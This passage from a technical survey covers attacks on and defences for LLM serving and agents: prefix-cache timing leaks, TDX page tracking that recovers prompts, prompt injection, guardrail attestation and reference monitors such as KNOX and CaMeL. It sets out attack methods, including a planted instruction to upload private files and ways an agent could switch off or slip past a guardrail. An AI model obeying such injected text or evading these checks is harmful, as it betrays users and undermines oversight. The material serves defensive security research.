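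Sun and colleagues used this pattern in an attack called SpliceLeak, which they tested on vLLM with LMCache. A single timing measurement gave the exact length of the hidden text. A language model then suggested likely words, and the attacker timed each guess, working backwards from the end of the text. The attack needed as few as 63 requests per token and succeeded in up to 100% of cases when the hidden text had a limited range of possible values. Free-form text should be harder to recover.

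The proposed defence pads text to whole chunks, which hides its exact length, and makes the work at the boundary take constant time. It reportedly removed nearly all of the timing difference with negligible loss of throughput.

### Four ways to protect the prefix cache

The simplest defence adds a salt for each tenant to the block hashes, which gives every tenant a separate cache. With salt *s* and hash function *H*, the hashes of a prompt's blocks are

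*h*₀ = *H*(*s*, block 0)

*h*ⱼ = *H*(*h*ⱼ₋₁, block *j*), for *j* > 0.

A different salt therefore changes every hash in the chain. Addagada derives the salt from the tenant's identity and a secret on the server, which prevents a tenant from using another tenant's salt.

Chu and colleagues' SafeKV isolates only private text. It marks every new block as private, then checks the text in the background. It uses fixed patterns for details such as email addresses, a small language model for less obvious cases and a larger one when the result is unclear. Blocks that pass become available to other tenants. If a block's later use looks like probing, SafeKV makes it private again.

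CacheSolidarity, a system by Pennas and colleagues, records who created each cached prefix, flags prefixes that other users reuse suspiciously and prevents further sharing of them. It does this without analyzing the meaning of the text, and only when an attacker could tell a cache hit from a miss.

Mirage keeps the whole cache shared and delays answers instead. Someone who is guessing a secret has to try many continuations of the same opening, so Mirage counts how many different continuations each user sends. It lets the first through at normal speed and starts delaying answers if the same user soon tries a second. Let *t* be the normal time to the first token and *Q* a time longer than about 97% of recent uncached requests took. Mirage adds

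max(0, *Q* − *t*)

to the release time of every token. Delaying only the first would let later tokens pile up and arrive in a burst, which would show that Mirage had held them back. On Llama 3 8B, a legitimate first request took 150 milliseconds, and the same request during an attack took 418.

| Defence | Effect on time to first token | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache per tenant | 2.3% to 38.9% longer in Chu and colleagues' tests, 44% to 46% on Yan and Zhang's largest model | Users within one tenant can still detect each other's requests |
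| SafeKV | Up to 40.58% less overhead than separate caches | The classifier may mistake private text for public |
| CacheSolidarity | Latency up to 30% lower than with separate caches | One confirming request may succeed before a prefix is flagged |
| Mirage | Within 1.5% of normal for public text | Each user gets one undelayed guess |

Separate caches lose more reuse when users have more text in common. Chu and colleagues found that users in one collection of conversations could reuse 25.49% of their text from other users and 7.06% from their own earlier requests. In a set of longer, multi-turn chats, users could reuse 9.45% from others and 31.47% from their own earlier requests, so separate caches would preserve most of the reuse there.

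### How much Mirage's proof guarantees

Yan and Zhang describe Mirage as a provable defence. They prove a limit on what an attacker can learn from each delayed answer, but acknowledge that the proof is conditional. It assumes that Mirage recognises the opening as sensitive and counts all guesses about it together. It also assumes that the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing about the cache beyond what the first token's timing does.

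The limit depends on δ, which measures how well the best possible test could distinguish a delayed cache hit from a real miss. Yan and Zhang estimated δ by training a classifier on repeated timing measurements. The classifier scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which they converted to δ = 2 × 0.53 − 1 = 0.06. At that value, an attacker would need about 1 / 0.06 ≈ 17 delayed requests to learn one bit.

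In another of their tests, a classifier that used only the gaps between tokens scored 0.63 on the 14-billion-parameter model. The same conversion gives δ = 0.26, or about four requests per bit. Both estimates are rough because the conversion requires a classifier's accuracy, and these scores measure something slightly different. Part of the higher score may also be noise. But a better classifier could raise the estimate further, so the proof doesn't establish a fixed limit on the leak.

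The undelayed first guess is a more practical problem. Yan and Zhang correctly argue that a single guess is unlikely to recover a secret with many possible values, but an attacker who wants to know whether a particular account number or diagnosis appears in someone's prompt needs only one. Because every logged-in user has a separate count, an attacker with many accounts also seems to get one undelayed guess from each.

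Counting all users together would close this gap, but it would slow down people who legitimately share text. In a stress test of that setting, Mirage delayed 93% of legitimate requests, which took 87 milliseconds instead of 25. An operator can also delay the first guess, but then a legitimate first request for sensitive cached text takes 417 milliseconds instead of 150.

An attacker could wait several minutes between guesses for Mirage's count to fade. In an idealised test, this approach recovered 76.5% of targets. Yan and Zhang consider the attack unrealistic because other traffic would push the victim's text out of the cache during the wait. But that depends on the service, as Chu and colleagues list cache lifetimes ranging from five minutes for Anthropic's Claude to hours or days for DeepSeek.

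### Page access in a confidential virtual machine

A customer can attack the prefix cache through the normal interface, but a hostile host can observe more, even when the guest is a confidential virtual machine. Intel TDX prevents the host from reading a guest's pages, but the host still manages physical memory. It can therefore have Intel's trusted module block a page temporarily, which has legitimate uses such as moving a guest to another machine. If the guest tries to use a blocked page, the guest stops and the host learns which page it needs.

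Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *TDXRay*, turned this into a way to follow a program:

1. The host blocks a group of the guest's pages.
2. The guest tries to use one of them and stops.
3. The host records the page, unblocks it and lets the guest continue.
4. When the guest needs another page in the group, the host blocks the previous page again and repeats the process.

The attack produces a list of the pages in the order the guest used them. Google's security review of TDX (2023) listed blocked private pages as a possible source of such leaks before Hornetz and colleagues demonstrated the attack on real hardware.

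A 4 KB page can hold many different items, so Hornetz and colleagues combined this method with a cache measurement that narrows each access to 64 bytes. When the host tries to read the guest's memory, it gets only zeros, but because the two share the processor's caches, the attempt takes a different amount of time if the guest has recently used that address. The host can then tell which of the page's 64 pieces the guest accessed.

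These access patterns matter because the tokenizer, which turns text into tokens, looks up each piece of text in a table. Each entry, such as the one for "Hello", stays at its own address, so the order of accesses reveals the prompt. The host first has to locate the entries by sending its own prompts, which took about six hours for Llama 3.2. The resulting map remains valid until the program restarts, and the host needs to observe each new prompt only once.

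Hornetz and colleagues tested the attack on 500 questions and 500 fictitious personal profiles:

| Result | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered exactly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Profiles with all card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

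For the questions, they used another language model to remove unrelated fragments from the recovered text. The profile results needed no such help.

The tests used a small virtual machine with one processor core, running the inference program llama.cpp entirely on the CPU. A confidential GPU wouldn't prevent the attack, because tokenization normally happens on the CPU. A busy vLLM server might produce a less orderly record of accesses, but Hornetz and colleagues didn't test one. Under GIFT, the user's device tokenizes the prompt before sending it, so the server's tokenizer wouldn't expose the prompt this way.

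Developers can prevent this leak with a *data-oblivious* table, in which lookups of different words produce indistinguishable patterns of memory access. In Hornetz and colleagues' tests, lookups took 52 to 369 times as long as with an ordinary table, but each token still took only microseconds, far less time than running the model. This change protects only the tokenizer, so other code whose memory accesses depend on secret text would need similar treatment.

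Hornetz and colleagues, who describe the attack in *TDXRay* (2026), notified Intel and several AI companies in November 2025. Intel says the attack relies on "architecturally permitted observation" of shared resources and recommends preventing it in the software inside the protected environment. AMD likewise classes the techniques as known behaviour that its own protection doesn't cover.

These responses leave the work to developers of serving software, who would have to find every place where secret text affects memory access. Hornetz and colleagues also propose hardware changes, such as letting a guest that never needs to move between machines forbid page blocking. This would stop the page tracking, but the cache leak would need a separate fix.

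### What isolation costs in throughput

Separate caches cost little while a GPU has spare capacity. Yan and Zhang measured the time to the first token, in milliseconds, when 64 tenants shared the same sensitive opening on a server running Llama 3 8B:

| Defence | 8 requests per second | 16 requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 542 |
| Mirage | 91 | 611 |
| SafeKV | 88 | 1,777 |
| Separate caches | 88 | 1,858 |

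At 16 requests per second, the GPU spent so much time recomputing the shared opening text for each tenant that requests queued. SafeKV did little better than separate caches because it correctly treated that text as private. In Chu and colleagues' own tests, which allowed more sharing, SafeKV achieved up to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches.

The gap depends on how much work the GPU has to repeat. Let *w* be the average GPU work per request with a shared cache, *p* the work needed to compute the shared opening, and *f* the fraction of requests that would have to recompute it under isolation. Sharing then raises the maximum throughput by a factor of

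1 + *f* × *p* / *w*.

In another test by Yan and Zhang, separate caches handled at most about 14 requests per second, and Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many. By this formula, isolation added about 60% to the GPU's work.

Operators can recover much of this loss if the common text is public and comes first. Addagada proposes adding the tenant's salt only where private text begins, so that everyone can share the earlier blocks. For a prompt with 2,000 public tokens followed by 119 private ones, Addagada estimates that this would keep about 93% of the time saved by full sharing. vLLM's current salt covers the whole prompt, so its developers would have to add a setting for where the private part starts.

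## Why separate memory does not separate influence inside the model

Unlike a side channel, prompt injection can change a model's answer. It needs no forbidden read or write, because the model is supposed to read the text that contains the attacker's instructions. The attack can therefore succeed even when page permissions and ownership labels work correctly.

### One token that reads two sources

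Suppose an operator's system prompt forbids the model to send email, and a user asks for a summary of an untrusted document. The model processes the system prompt and the request, then the document, and then starts its answer.

Most language models process tokens in order, so the document can't affect the keys and values already cached for the system prompt. This holds in every layer because no position attends to later ones. A framework could therefore store the prompt's part of the KV cache on separate memory pages and make them read-only, which would also protect other users who share the cached copy.

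The answer doesn't get the same protection. To produce the next token, the GPU compares the latest token's query vector *q* with the key *k*ⱼ of every position *j* so far. It gives each position a weight

*a*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*),

where *d* is the number of values in each vector. It then combines the stored values in proportion to these weights:

output = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ *v*ⱼ.

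For a small example, let *d* = 1 and *q* = 1, and consider only one token of the system prompt and one of the document. Suppose a positive output makes the model more likely to refuse to send an email, and a negative output makes it more likely to send one.

| Document | Prompt's key and value | Document's key and value | Weights of prompt and document | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.73 |
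| Hostile | 1 and 1 | 3 and −1 | 0.12 and 0.88 | −0.76 |

For the hostile document, the prompt's weight is e¹ / (e¹ + e³) ≈ 0.12, and the output is 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × (−1) = −0.76, so the model leans towards sending the email. The prompt's key and value are the same in both rows, so a check of the protected memory would find nothing wrong.

A real model does this calculation many times. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers with 64 *attention heads* each. Every head makes its own comparison with its own queries, although groups of heads share keys and values. After the first layer, the query can reflect the document, so the document also affects which parts of the prompt the model attends to.

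### Why there is no execute permission to remove

Processors once had a similar problem. An attacker could send machine code disguised as data, such as part of an image, and then exploit a bug to make the CPU run it. Operating systems now use *data execution prevention*, which marks memory that holds data as non-executable. The MMU distinguishes instruction fetches from ordinary reads, so if the CPU tries to fetch an instruction from a page without execute permission, the CPU faults before the attacker's code runs.

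A model has no such fetch for hardware to check. The GPU executes only the instructions in its kernels, and the same kernels process both documents in the example. All tokens, including the operator's, are data. Marking a document's part of the KV cache as non-executable would have no effect because the GPU never tries to execute the cache.

A program written in a language such as Python is a closer comparison. The interpreter can read the program's text and carry out its commands even when that text is stored in non-executable memory. But an interpreter runs one command at a time, so a programmer can add a check before each one. An attention head combines values from many positions at once, and the calculation has no distinct step at which the model starts to follow instructions in the document.

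Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, describe defences against prompt injection as attempts to give language models something like data execution prevention. They conclude that these defences don't provide the robust boundary that the hardware version does. They examined four AI agents, programs in which a model uses tools in a loop. All four, including two designed with security as a main goal, put trusted and untrusted data into the same model context.

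Even separating code from data in hardware was slow and incomplete. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) note in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that AMD introduced non-executable pages in 2003, about three decades after researchers first described the danger. Attackers then got around this protection by chaining together pieces of code that were already executable.

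### The argument that instructions and data are inseparable

Pant and colleagues argue that current models can't guarantee protection from prompt injection. Each token enters the model as a vector called an *embedding*. A word such as "write" has the same embedding in a system prompt as in a hostile document, so the embedding doesn't show where the word came from.

The argument concerns a model's *control decisions*, such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or save something to long-term memory. These decisions may depend on what an untrusted text means, but not on how its author encoded it. Let *C*(*s*, *u*) be the probabilities of the model's control decisions after it reads system prompt *s* and untrusted text *u*. The required property is

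*C*(*s*, *u*) = *C*(*s*, *u*′) whenever *u* and *u*′ have the same meaning.

A model that refuses a harmful request in plain English should therefore also refuse it in Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Untrusted text affects the calculations behind the control decisions, as in the attention example.
- The model has to infer a text's source from the same internal vectors that represent its content, and the vectors for trusted and untrusted text overlap.
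- A text has a practically unlimited number of encodings, while training covers only a finite number of them.

The overlap limits how well any detector can infer the source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − *D*),

where *D* measures the difference between the two groups of vectors, from 0 if they are distributed identically to 1 if they don't overlap. At *D* = 0.9, even the best detector would be wrong 5% of the time.

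Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared processing can guarantee the property for every input. Three kinds of design fall outside the theorem:

- Separate encoders process trusted and untrusted text, which then interact only through a restricted interface.
- Hard attention masks prevent the calculations behind control decisions from reading untrusted text.
- A program outside the model makes the control decisions.

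The theorem is weaker than the word "impossible" suggests. Its proof shows that correct behaviour on a finite set of examples doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on an encoding that training never covered. The final step concludes that the property fails on such an encoding, but this doesn't follow, since a model might still handle it correctly. The argument supports only the claim that training alone doesn't guarantee the property.

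The property also differs from resistance to prompt injection. A model would satisfy it perfectly if it obeyed every planted instruction regardless of encoding, or if it refused every request and never used a tool.

The experiments add little to the proof. Pant and colleagues tried five attack techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused all five. The attacks changed the wording and length of the answers, but the researchers acknowledge that these changes don't directly violate their property. They cite better evidence from earlier work, which found meaningless strings of tokens that made several models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

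*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches a related result about filters that rewrite prompts before the model sees them. A filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways must also leave some prompt on the boundary between safe and unsafe unchanged, so it can't make every output safe. Because text comes in separate tokens, the proof uses smooth curves drawn through a filter's observed behaviour, and the boundary point on such a curve may not correspond to any prompt a person could type.

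### ASIDE: a different embedding for data

If shared embeddings hide the source of a token, one response is to give data different embeddings. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. The model splits the vector into pairs of numbers and changes each pair as follows:

(*x*₁, *x*₂) → (−*x*₂, *x*₁).

The pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The surrounding application decides which text is data, so an attacker can't avoid the rotation by adding markers to a document. The rotation adds no parameters, but the model needs further training to learn what it means. Zverev and colleagues used about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and inputs, none of which were attacks.

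The ASIDE paper measured separation by adding an unrelated instruction to either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores highly if it follows the instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. ASIDE raised the scores of all six models tested, compared with versions that kept the original architecture and used special markers and a prompt explaining which part was data. The gains ranged from 12.3 percentage points for Llama 2 7B to 44.1 for Mistral 7B. Qwen 3 8B rose from 45.3% to 71.4%.

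ASIDE also reduced the success of planted instructions, though many still worked. The table shows averages across the six models:

| Test | Attack success without ASIDE | With ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in ordinary text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| Instructions hidden in code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Instruction after the data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| Instruction before and after the data | 45% | 36% |

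Zverev and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell instructions from data using the model's internal vectors. With ASIDE, the classifier was right every time from the first layer. With the ordinary model, it was also reliable after several layers, which casts some doubt on how much the vectors overlap in practice. A model can therefore have clear information about a token's source and still follow instructions in the data, which helps to explain the remaining attacks.

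ASIDE does not seem to provide the architectural separation that would fall outside Pant and colleagues' theorem, though they cite it as an early example. The rotation labels the document's tokens, but the output position still receives information from them through ordinary attention, and only training determines how the model uses the label.

A newer study, *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found a more practical problem. With ASIDE applied, GPT-OSS-20B rarely produced usable tool calls, so it completed only 10% of the tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that encounter planted instructions, and almost none on three similar benchmarks. Three of ASIDE's original developers took part in the study, so careless setup by a competing group is an unlikely explanation.

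Shilov and colleagues suspect that the training data was too narrow. The model answered single questions almost as well as before, scoring 71.7% on a test of academic knowledge, down from 72.0%. When the prompt began with five worked examples, it scored 52.1%, down from 68.3%. The original ASIDE experiments covered only single exchanges, so these results don't contradict them. But agents receive much of their untrusted input as tool results, where this form of ASIDE doesn't work.

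### Contextual Integrity Verification: blocking attention

Contextual Integrity Verification (CIV) tries to replace the learned response with a rule that the model can't break. It gives every token a trust level (Gupta, 2025, *Can AI Keep a Secret?*). In one example from the paper, the system prompt has level 100, the user 80 and web content 20. A cryptographic signature on each label prevents an attacker from raising the level.

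CIV then changes the attention scores. Let *i* be the position that reads, *j* the position it reads from, and *T* the trust level. The paper gives this formula:

score(*i*, *j*) = −∞, if *T*(*i*) < *T*(*j*)

score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*, otherwise.

The exponential of −∞ is 0, so a blocked position gets a weight of exactly zero. Gupta claims *non-interference*, which here means that changing a low-trust token can't change the model's final vector at any higher-trust position.

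However, the printed formula blocks reading in the wrong direction. The claim requires that higher-trust positions not read web content, but the formula prevents web content from reading the system prompt, because 20 is less than 100. That may help keep the prompt secret, but a user's message that follows a web document can still read it, because 80 is not less than 20. The condition should be *T*(*i*) > *T*(*j*). This may be only a slip in the notation, since the proof describes the correct direction.

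The proof works with the corrected condition. A position can read only from positions whose trust is at least as high as its own, and the same restriction applied to those positions in every earlier layer. Information from a low-trust token therefore cannot reach a position with higher trust, directly or indirectly.

The difficulty is the position that produces the answer, because it needs a trust level too:

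- **High trust.** The position can't read the document. In the attention example, the document's weight is 0 and the output is always 1, so the model is safe from the document but can't summarise it.
- **Low trust.** The position can read both the document and the operator's instructions. The model can write the summary, but non-interference doesn't protect the answer, which the document may have changed.

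CIV gives each generated token the lowest trust level among the tokens before it, so tokens generated after the untrusted document have low trust. The theorem therefore protects a later user message from the document's influence, but not the answer or any tool call in it. It adds little protection for the system prompt, whose tokens come before the document and can't attend to it anyway.

In tests, which are separate from the theorem, CIV blocked every attack in two fixed collections of 100 and 246 prompts. Without CIV, 54% of the attacks in the first collection and 48% in the second succeeded. On ten kinds of harmless task, 93.1% of the output tokens matched those of the unprotected model. CIV increased the time per request from about 4.4 seconds to 9.2.

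If attackers chose their prompts at random from the same collections, no successes in 346 attempts would suggest a true success rate below about 0.9%. But real attackers keep changing a prompt until it works, which these tests didn't include. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of CIV.

### What an exact mask can guarantee

*What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) tested a simpler mask that hides a marked stretch of text from every position outside it. In ten models with 0.5 to 120 billion parameters, replacing the hidden text with other text of the same length did not change a single bit of any internal value outside that stretch.

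This guarantee does not cover the length and position of the hidden text, which can still affect the answer, so an application that needs to conceal the length has to pad the text to a fixed size. The guarantee also requires the GPU kernels to give the same result every time, regardless of which other requests are in the batch. Some models pass information between tokens through a running summary as well as through attention, and the server has to recompute that summary without the hidden text.

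The protection also stops the model from using the marked text. The unprotected models recovered all eight test facts from that text, and the masked models recovered none. An exact mask is therefore useful for material that people should see but the model should ignore. It can't protect a model that has to summarise the same material.

Memory isolation still matters for such a mask. The serving software stores the labels and builds the mask, so an attacker who can alter either can remove the barrier. The labels and mask belong with the other safety-relevant state, behind page permissions or in a separate protected environment.

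### Reducing attention without cutting it off

Shilov and colleagues propose a compromise, also called *Heads of Security*, in which the model learns how much each head should attend to untrusted text. Some heads mainly help the model follow instructions, while others copy or process content. The heads that help with instructions can attend very little to the untrusted text while other heads continue to process it.

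Each head has learned *gates* between 0 and 1 for different kinds of source. If *G*ⱼ is the gate for position *j*, its attention weight becomes

*a*ⱼ = *G*ⱼ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σᵢ *G*ᵢ exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*).

The gate makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. In the earlier example, suppose the gate is 1 for the prompt and 0.1 for the hostile document. The document's weight falls from 0.88 to 0.42, and the output rises from −0.76 to 0.15, so the model again leans towards refusing. But if the attacker finds wording that raises the document's key from 3 to 4, the output falls to −0.34 and the model no longer leans towards refusing.

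Shilov and colleagues trained another language model to rewrite planted instructions until they worked. The best attacker trained this way succeeded in 97% of cases against GPT-OSS-20B without a defence and in 10% with the gates. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 99% and 1%. The rates with the gates may understate the risk, because an attacker model that almost never succeeds in training gets little feedback to learn from.

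An attacker with access to the model's weights did better, reaching a 50% success rate against the gates, but needed about three times as much computation as against the unprotected model. The gates had little effect on ordinary performance, and the model could still use tools.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, combine labels in the embeddings with a learned penalty on attention to untrusted text. They report attack success close to zero on four sets of tests. However, their training examples label only the planted instruction as untrusted and the rest of the document as permitted content. An application can't label text this way unless it has already found the attack. They suggest labelling all external text as untrusted by default, but the model has learned to suppress text with that label, so it could be worse at using ordinary documents.

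The table separates what each design proves from what its tests found.

| Design | Can the answer use untrusted text? | Proved | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIDE | Yes | Nothing about the answer | Fewer successful attacks, but very poor tool use |
| CIV with the corrected mask | Yes | Low-trust text can't affect higher-trust positions | No results for the corrected formula as such; the tested system stopped 346 fixed prompts |
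| Exact mask | No | Hidden text of a fixed length can't affect anything outside it | Identical values in ten models |
| Learned gates | Yes | Nothing about the answer | 1% to 10% success for trained attackers, more with access to the weights |

None of these designs lets an answer use untrusted text while guaranteeing that the text can't steer the answer. A summary has to change when the document changes, so a rule that blocked all influence would also make summarizing impossible. A useful guarantee would have to let the document supply facts but not commands, and nobody has expressed that distinction as a condition on attention weights or memory accesses.

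### When the same words can be honest or hostile

Perfect labels would still leave some cases undecided, because users sometimes want an assistant to act on information in untrusted text. Suppose an assistant handling a user's email receives a message saying that the finance department has approved sending a report to an outside auditor. The message comes from outside, so it carries the same label whether the approval is real or an attacker invented it.

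*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) proves that no policy can avoid both errors if the agent receives identical information in the two cases. The agent will sometimes obey the attacker if it sends the report and sometimes fail the user if it refuses. The theorem doesn't show that every deployment contains two such cases.

The assistant can distinguish the two cases if it can check the approval with a trusted source, such as the finance department's own records. The attacker then has to alter those records or interfere with the check, and memory isolation can help prevent both.

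## Safety checks that run outside the model in protected memory

A model that has read a hostile document may request a harmful action, but another program has to carry it out. An operator can therefore let the model read untrusted text and have a separate component with its own memory decide which actions to allow.

### What a reference monitor must do

Security engineers call such a component a *reference monitor* and usually trace the idea to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks each request to use something protected, such as a file or an email account. It has to meet three requirements:

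- The system must always invoke it, so that no request can reach the protected resource by another route.
- It must be tamper-proof, so that the program under supervision can't change its code, memory or rules.
- It must be small enough for people to verify by analysis and testing.

Hardware is best at making a monitor tamper-proof. Page permissions, virtual machines and TEEs can all stop a hijacked serving framework from writing to the monitor's memory.

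Hardware can also help prevent software from bypassing a monitor. If an email account's password is stored only in the monitor's protected memory, a hijacked framework can't log in and has to send its messages through the monitor. But the designer must find every way around the monitor, and a forgotten copy of the password in a log file would be enough to bypass it.

No hardware feature can show that the monitor's code is correct. Attestation identifies the code, which helps only if someone has reviewed it. Isolation makes that review easier because reviewers can exclude the serving framework from the trusted computing base and concentrate on a much smaller program.

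A monitor that meets all three requirements still enforces only the rules it has. If the rules allow email to anyone in the user's contacts, an attacker who is one of those contacts can receive the user's files.

### Proof-of-Guardrail: evidence that a check ran

People who use someone else's AI agent can't see whether its advertised safety check runs. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, consider a developer who skips or weakens the check, carelessly or on purpose. Their system runs a public *wrapper* program in a TEE. The wrapper contains the check, called a guardrail, and passes the agent's inputs and outputs through it. It can also pass tool calls through the guardrail.

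1. The developer starts the wrapper, and the TEE computes a hash *m* of its code.
2. The developer loads the private agent, including its system prompt. The agent is not part of the measured code, so the developer doesn't have to publish it.
3. A user sends a message *x*, and the agent produces an answer *r* under the guardrail's supervision.
4. The wrapper computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), and the TEE signs a document that contains *m* and *d*.
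5. The user checks the signature, compares *m* with the hash of the published wrapper, and compares *d* with the hash of the message and answer.

*m* changes if the developer changes one line of the guardrail, and *d* no longer matches if the developer edits the answer afterwards. Jin and colleagues tested verification with modified guardrail code 10 times, and with altered attestations and altered answers 100 times each. It caught every case. Hashes and signatures are meant to detect such changes, so the tests mainly confirm that the implementation works.

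They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with one guardrail for unsafe content and another for factual errors:

| Step | Without a TEE | With a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 content check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Answer in the content test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Answer in the fact test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

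Signing added about 0.1 seconds, and the user's verification took 5 milliseconds. Response times varied widely between requests, so the percentages are rough. The server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as a small ordinary one, mainly because the TEE has to hold the whole guardrail runtime in memory.

Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the result as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe texts, and 41% of the texts it flagged were safe. An unsafe answer can therefore come with a valid proof. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent whose harmful answers get past it.

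The wrapper could have a flaw. The TEE doesn't measure the agent, so an agent that could run commands inside the TEE might switch off the guardrail without changing *m*. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to prompts and other material that can't execute.

The proof also depends on outside services, since both the agent's model and Llama Guard ran behind external APIs in the tests. The signed hash covered the code that called Llama Guard but not Llama Guard's weights, so a change to those weights would have left *m* unchanged. To make such a change detectable, an operator could run the guard model inside a protected environment and include its weights in the measurement.

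### KNOX: a separate policy for each prompt

Proof-of-Guardrail uses one published check for every request, whereas *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that derives a new policy from each prompt. The system is designed for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments required by the EU's AI Act, where a regulator needs evidence of what an agent did but the company wants to keep its weights secret.

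A *planner* model reads the user's prompt before any untrusted text arrives and lists the tool calls the task should need. KNOX turns this list into a policy. A second model, the *executor*, then does the work and reads the tool results, while a reference monitor checks each call the executor requests against the policy.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fetch product reviews and email a summary to a colleague. One review contains an instruction to open a terminal and upload private files. The executor may obey and request the terminal, but the monitor compares a hash of the requested call α with a hash of the next expected call *e*ⱼ:

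*H*(α) = *H*(*e*ⱼ).

The tool, its parameters and its place in the sequence must all match. The terminal call doesn't, so the monitor blocks it.

The monitor can't see what a permitted tool does while it runs, and an attacker might exploit a bug in that tool. KNOX therefore derives three further limits from the plan, which the Linux kernel enforces:

- *seccomp* filters system calls by number. If a task needs neither, the executor can't start another program or open a network connection.
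- *Landlock* restricts which files the executor can reach. seccomp can't do this, because it sees that a program wants to open a file but not the file's name.
- Resource limits cap totals such as the number of processes, since a call that is harmless once can crash a machine if a program repeats it without end.

KNOX also stops the agent after a timeout or a signal from the user, and it uses a language model to check whether each disclosure of personal data complies with privacy law.

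The monitor records every action and verdict. Let *m*ᵢ be the hash of record *i* and *n*ᵢ its sequence number, and let ‖ mean joining values end to end. KNOX computes

*c*ᵢ = *H*(*c*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *n*ᵢ ‖ *m*ᵢ).

Each value depends on all the earlier records, so editing, removing or reordering any of them changes the final value. A single hardware signature over that value, together with a hash of the log's structure, protects the whole log. Several regulators can check the log independently without seeing the weights.

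Intel TDX measures the kernel and other software the virtual machine starts with. Its attestation report can also include hashes of the policy and the log, but it doesn't directly show that the kernel installed the seccomp, Landlock and resource limits for a particular prompt. Duddu and colleagues propose adding the installed filters to one of TDX's measurement registers.

The planner, executor and monitor also share one confidential virtual machine, so only the guest's kernel separates the executor from the monitor. An attacker who took over that kernel could remove the limits and change the monitor. TDX and SEV-SNP allow partitions within a confidential virtual machine, and these could provide a stronger boundary, but KNOX doesn't use them.

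In tests with three executor models, the monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan and allowed every call that followed it, as expected from comparing hashes. The tests of system calls were more informative. In a set of 100 cases, the monitor alone stopped 74% of unauthorised actions, and adding kernel limits stopped them all. The privacy judge was less reliable. It blocked 81.8% to 100% of forbidden disclosures, depending on the executor, and allowed 90% to 96% of lawful ones.

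KNOX added less than 1% to the running time of an agent already inside a TEE. That figure covers records, hashes and signatures but not the privacy judge's running time. The tests included 333 tools from 40 applications, but each tool was a stand-in that returned placeholder results.

Requiring parameters to match exactly may be a bigger obstacle in practice. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the planner can't know the amount before anyone has read it. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that KNOX may block harmless actions but consider this acceptable in a sandbox, where a regulator can use the share of blocked actions to judge whether an agent is ready for release. Blocking harmless actions would be harder to accept in an everyday service.

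### CaMeL: control flow from the user's request

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, can handle values that nobody knows in advance. A *privileged* model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short Python program. A *quarantined* model extracts information from untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. For a request to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, the program might be:

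```
email = latest_email(sender="Bob")
payee, amount = extract(email)
pay(payee, amount)
```

Suppose the invoice also contains an instruction to pay Mallory £1,000. The instruction may cause the quarantined model to return strange values, but it never reaches the privileged model, and the program still has only one payment line. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a new one.

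The attacker can still name Mallory as the payee on the invoice itself. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its origin and permitted uses. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels by running policies, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as Python functions. A policy might block payment to a recipient whose name came from an email unless the user confirms it.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL with five models on the AgentDojo benchmark. Without attacks, the agents completed about 26% to 53% of their tasks, depending on the model, and at most 1.8% of attacks succeeded. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight filters, partly because the model has to write a program instead of choosing one tool.

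In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that switching on its policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed. A score for CaMeL is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether the checks were on. Without them, CaMeL protects the sequence of actions but not the data that goes into each action.

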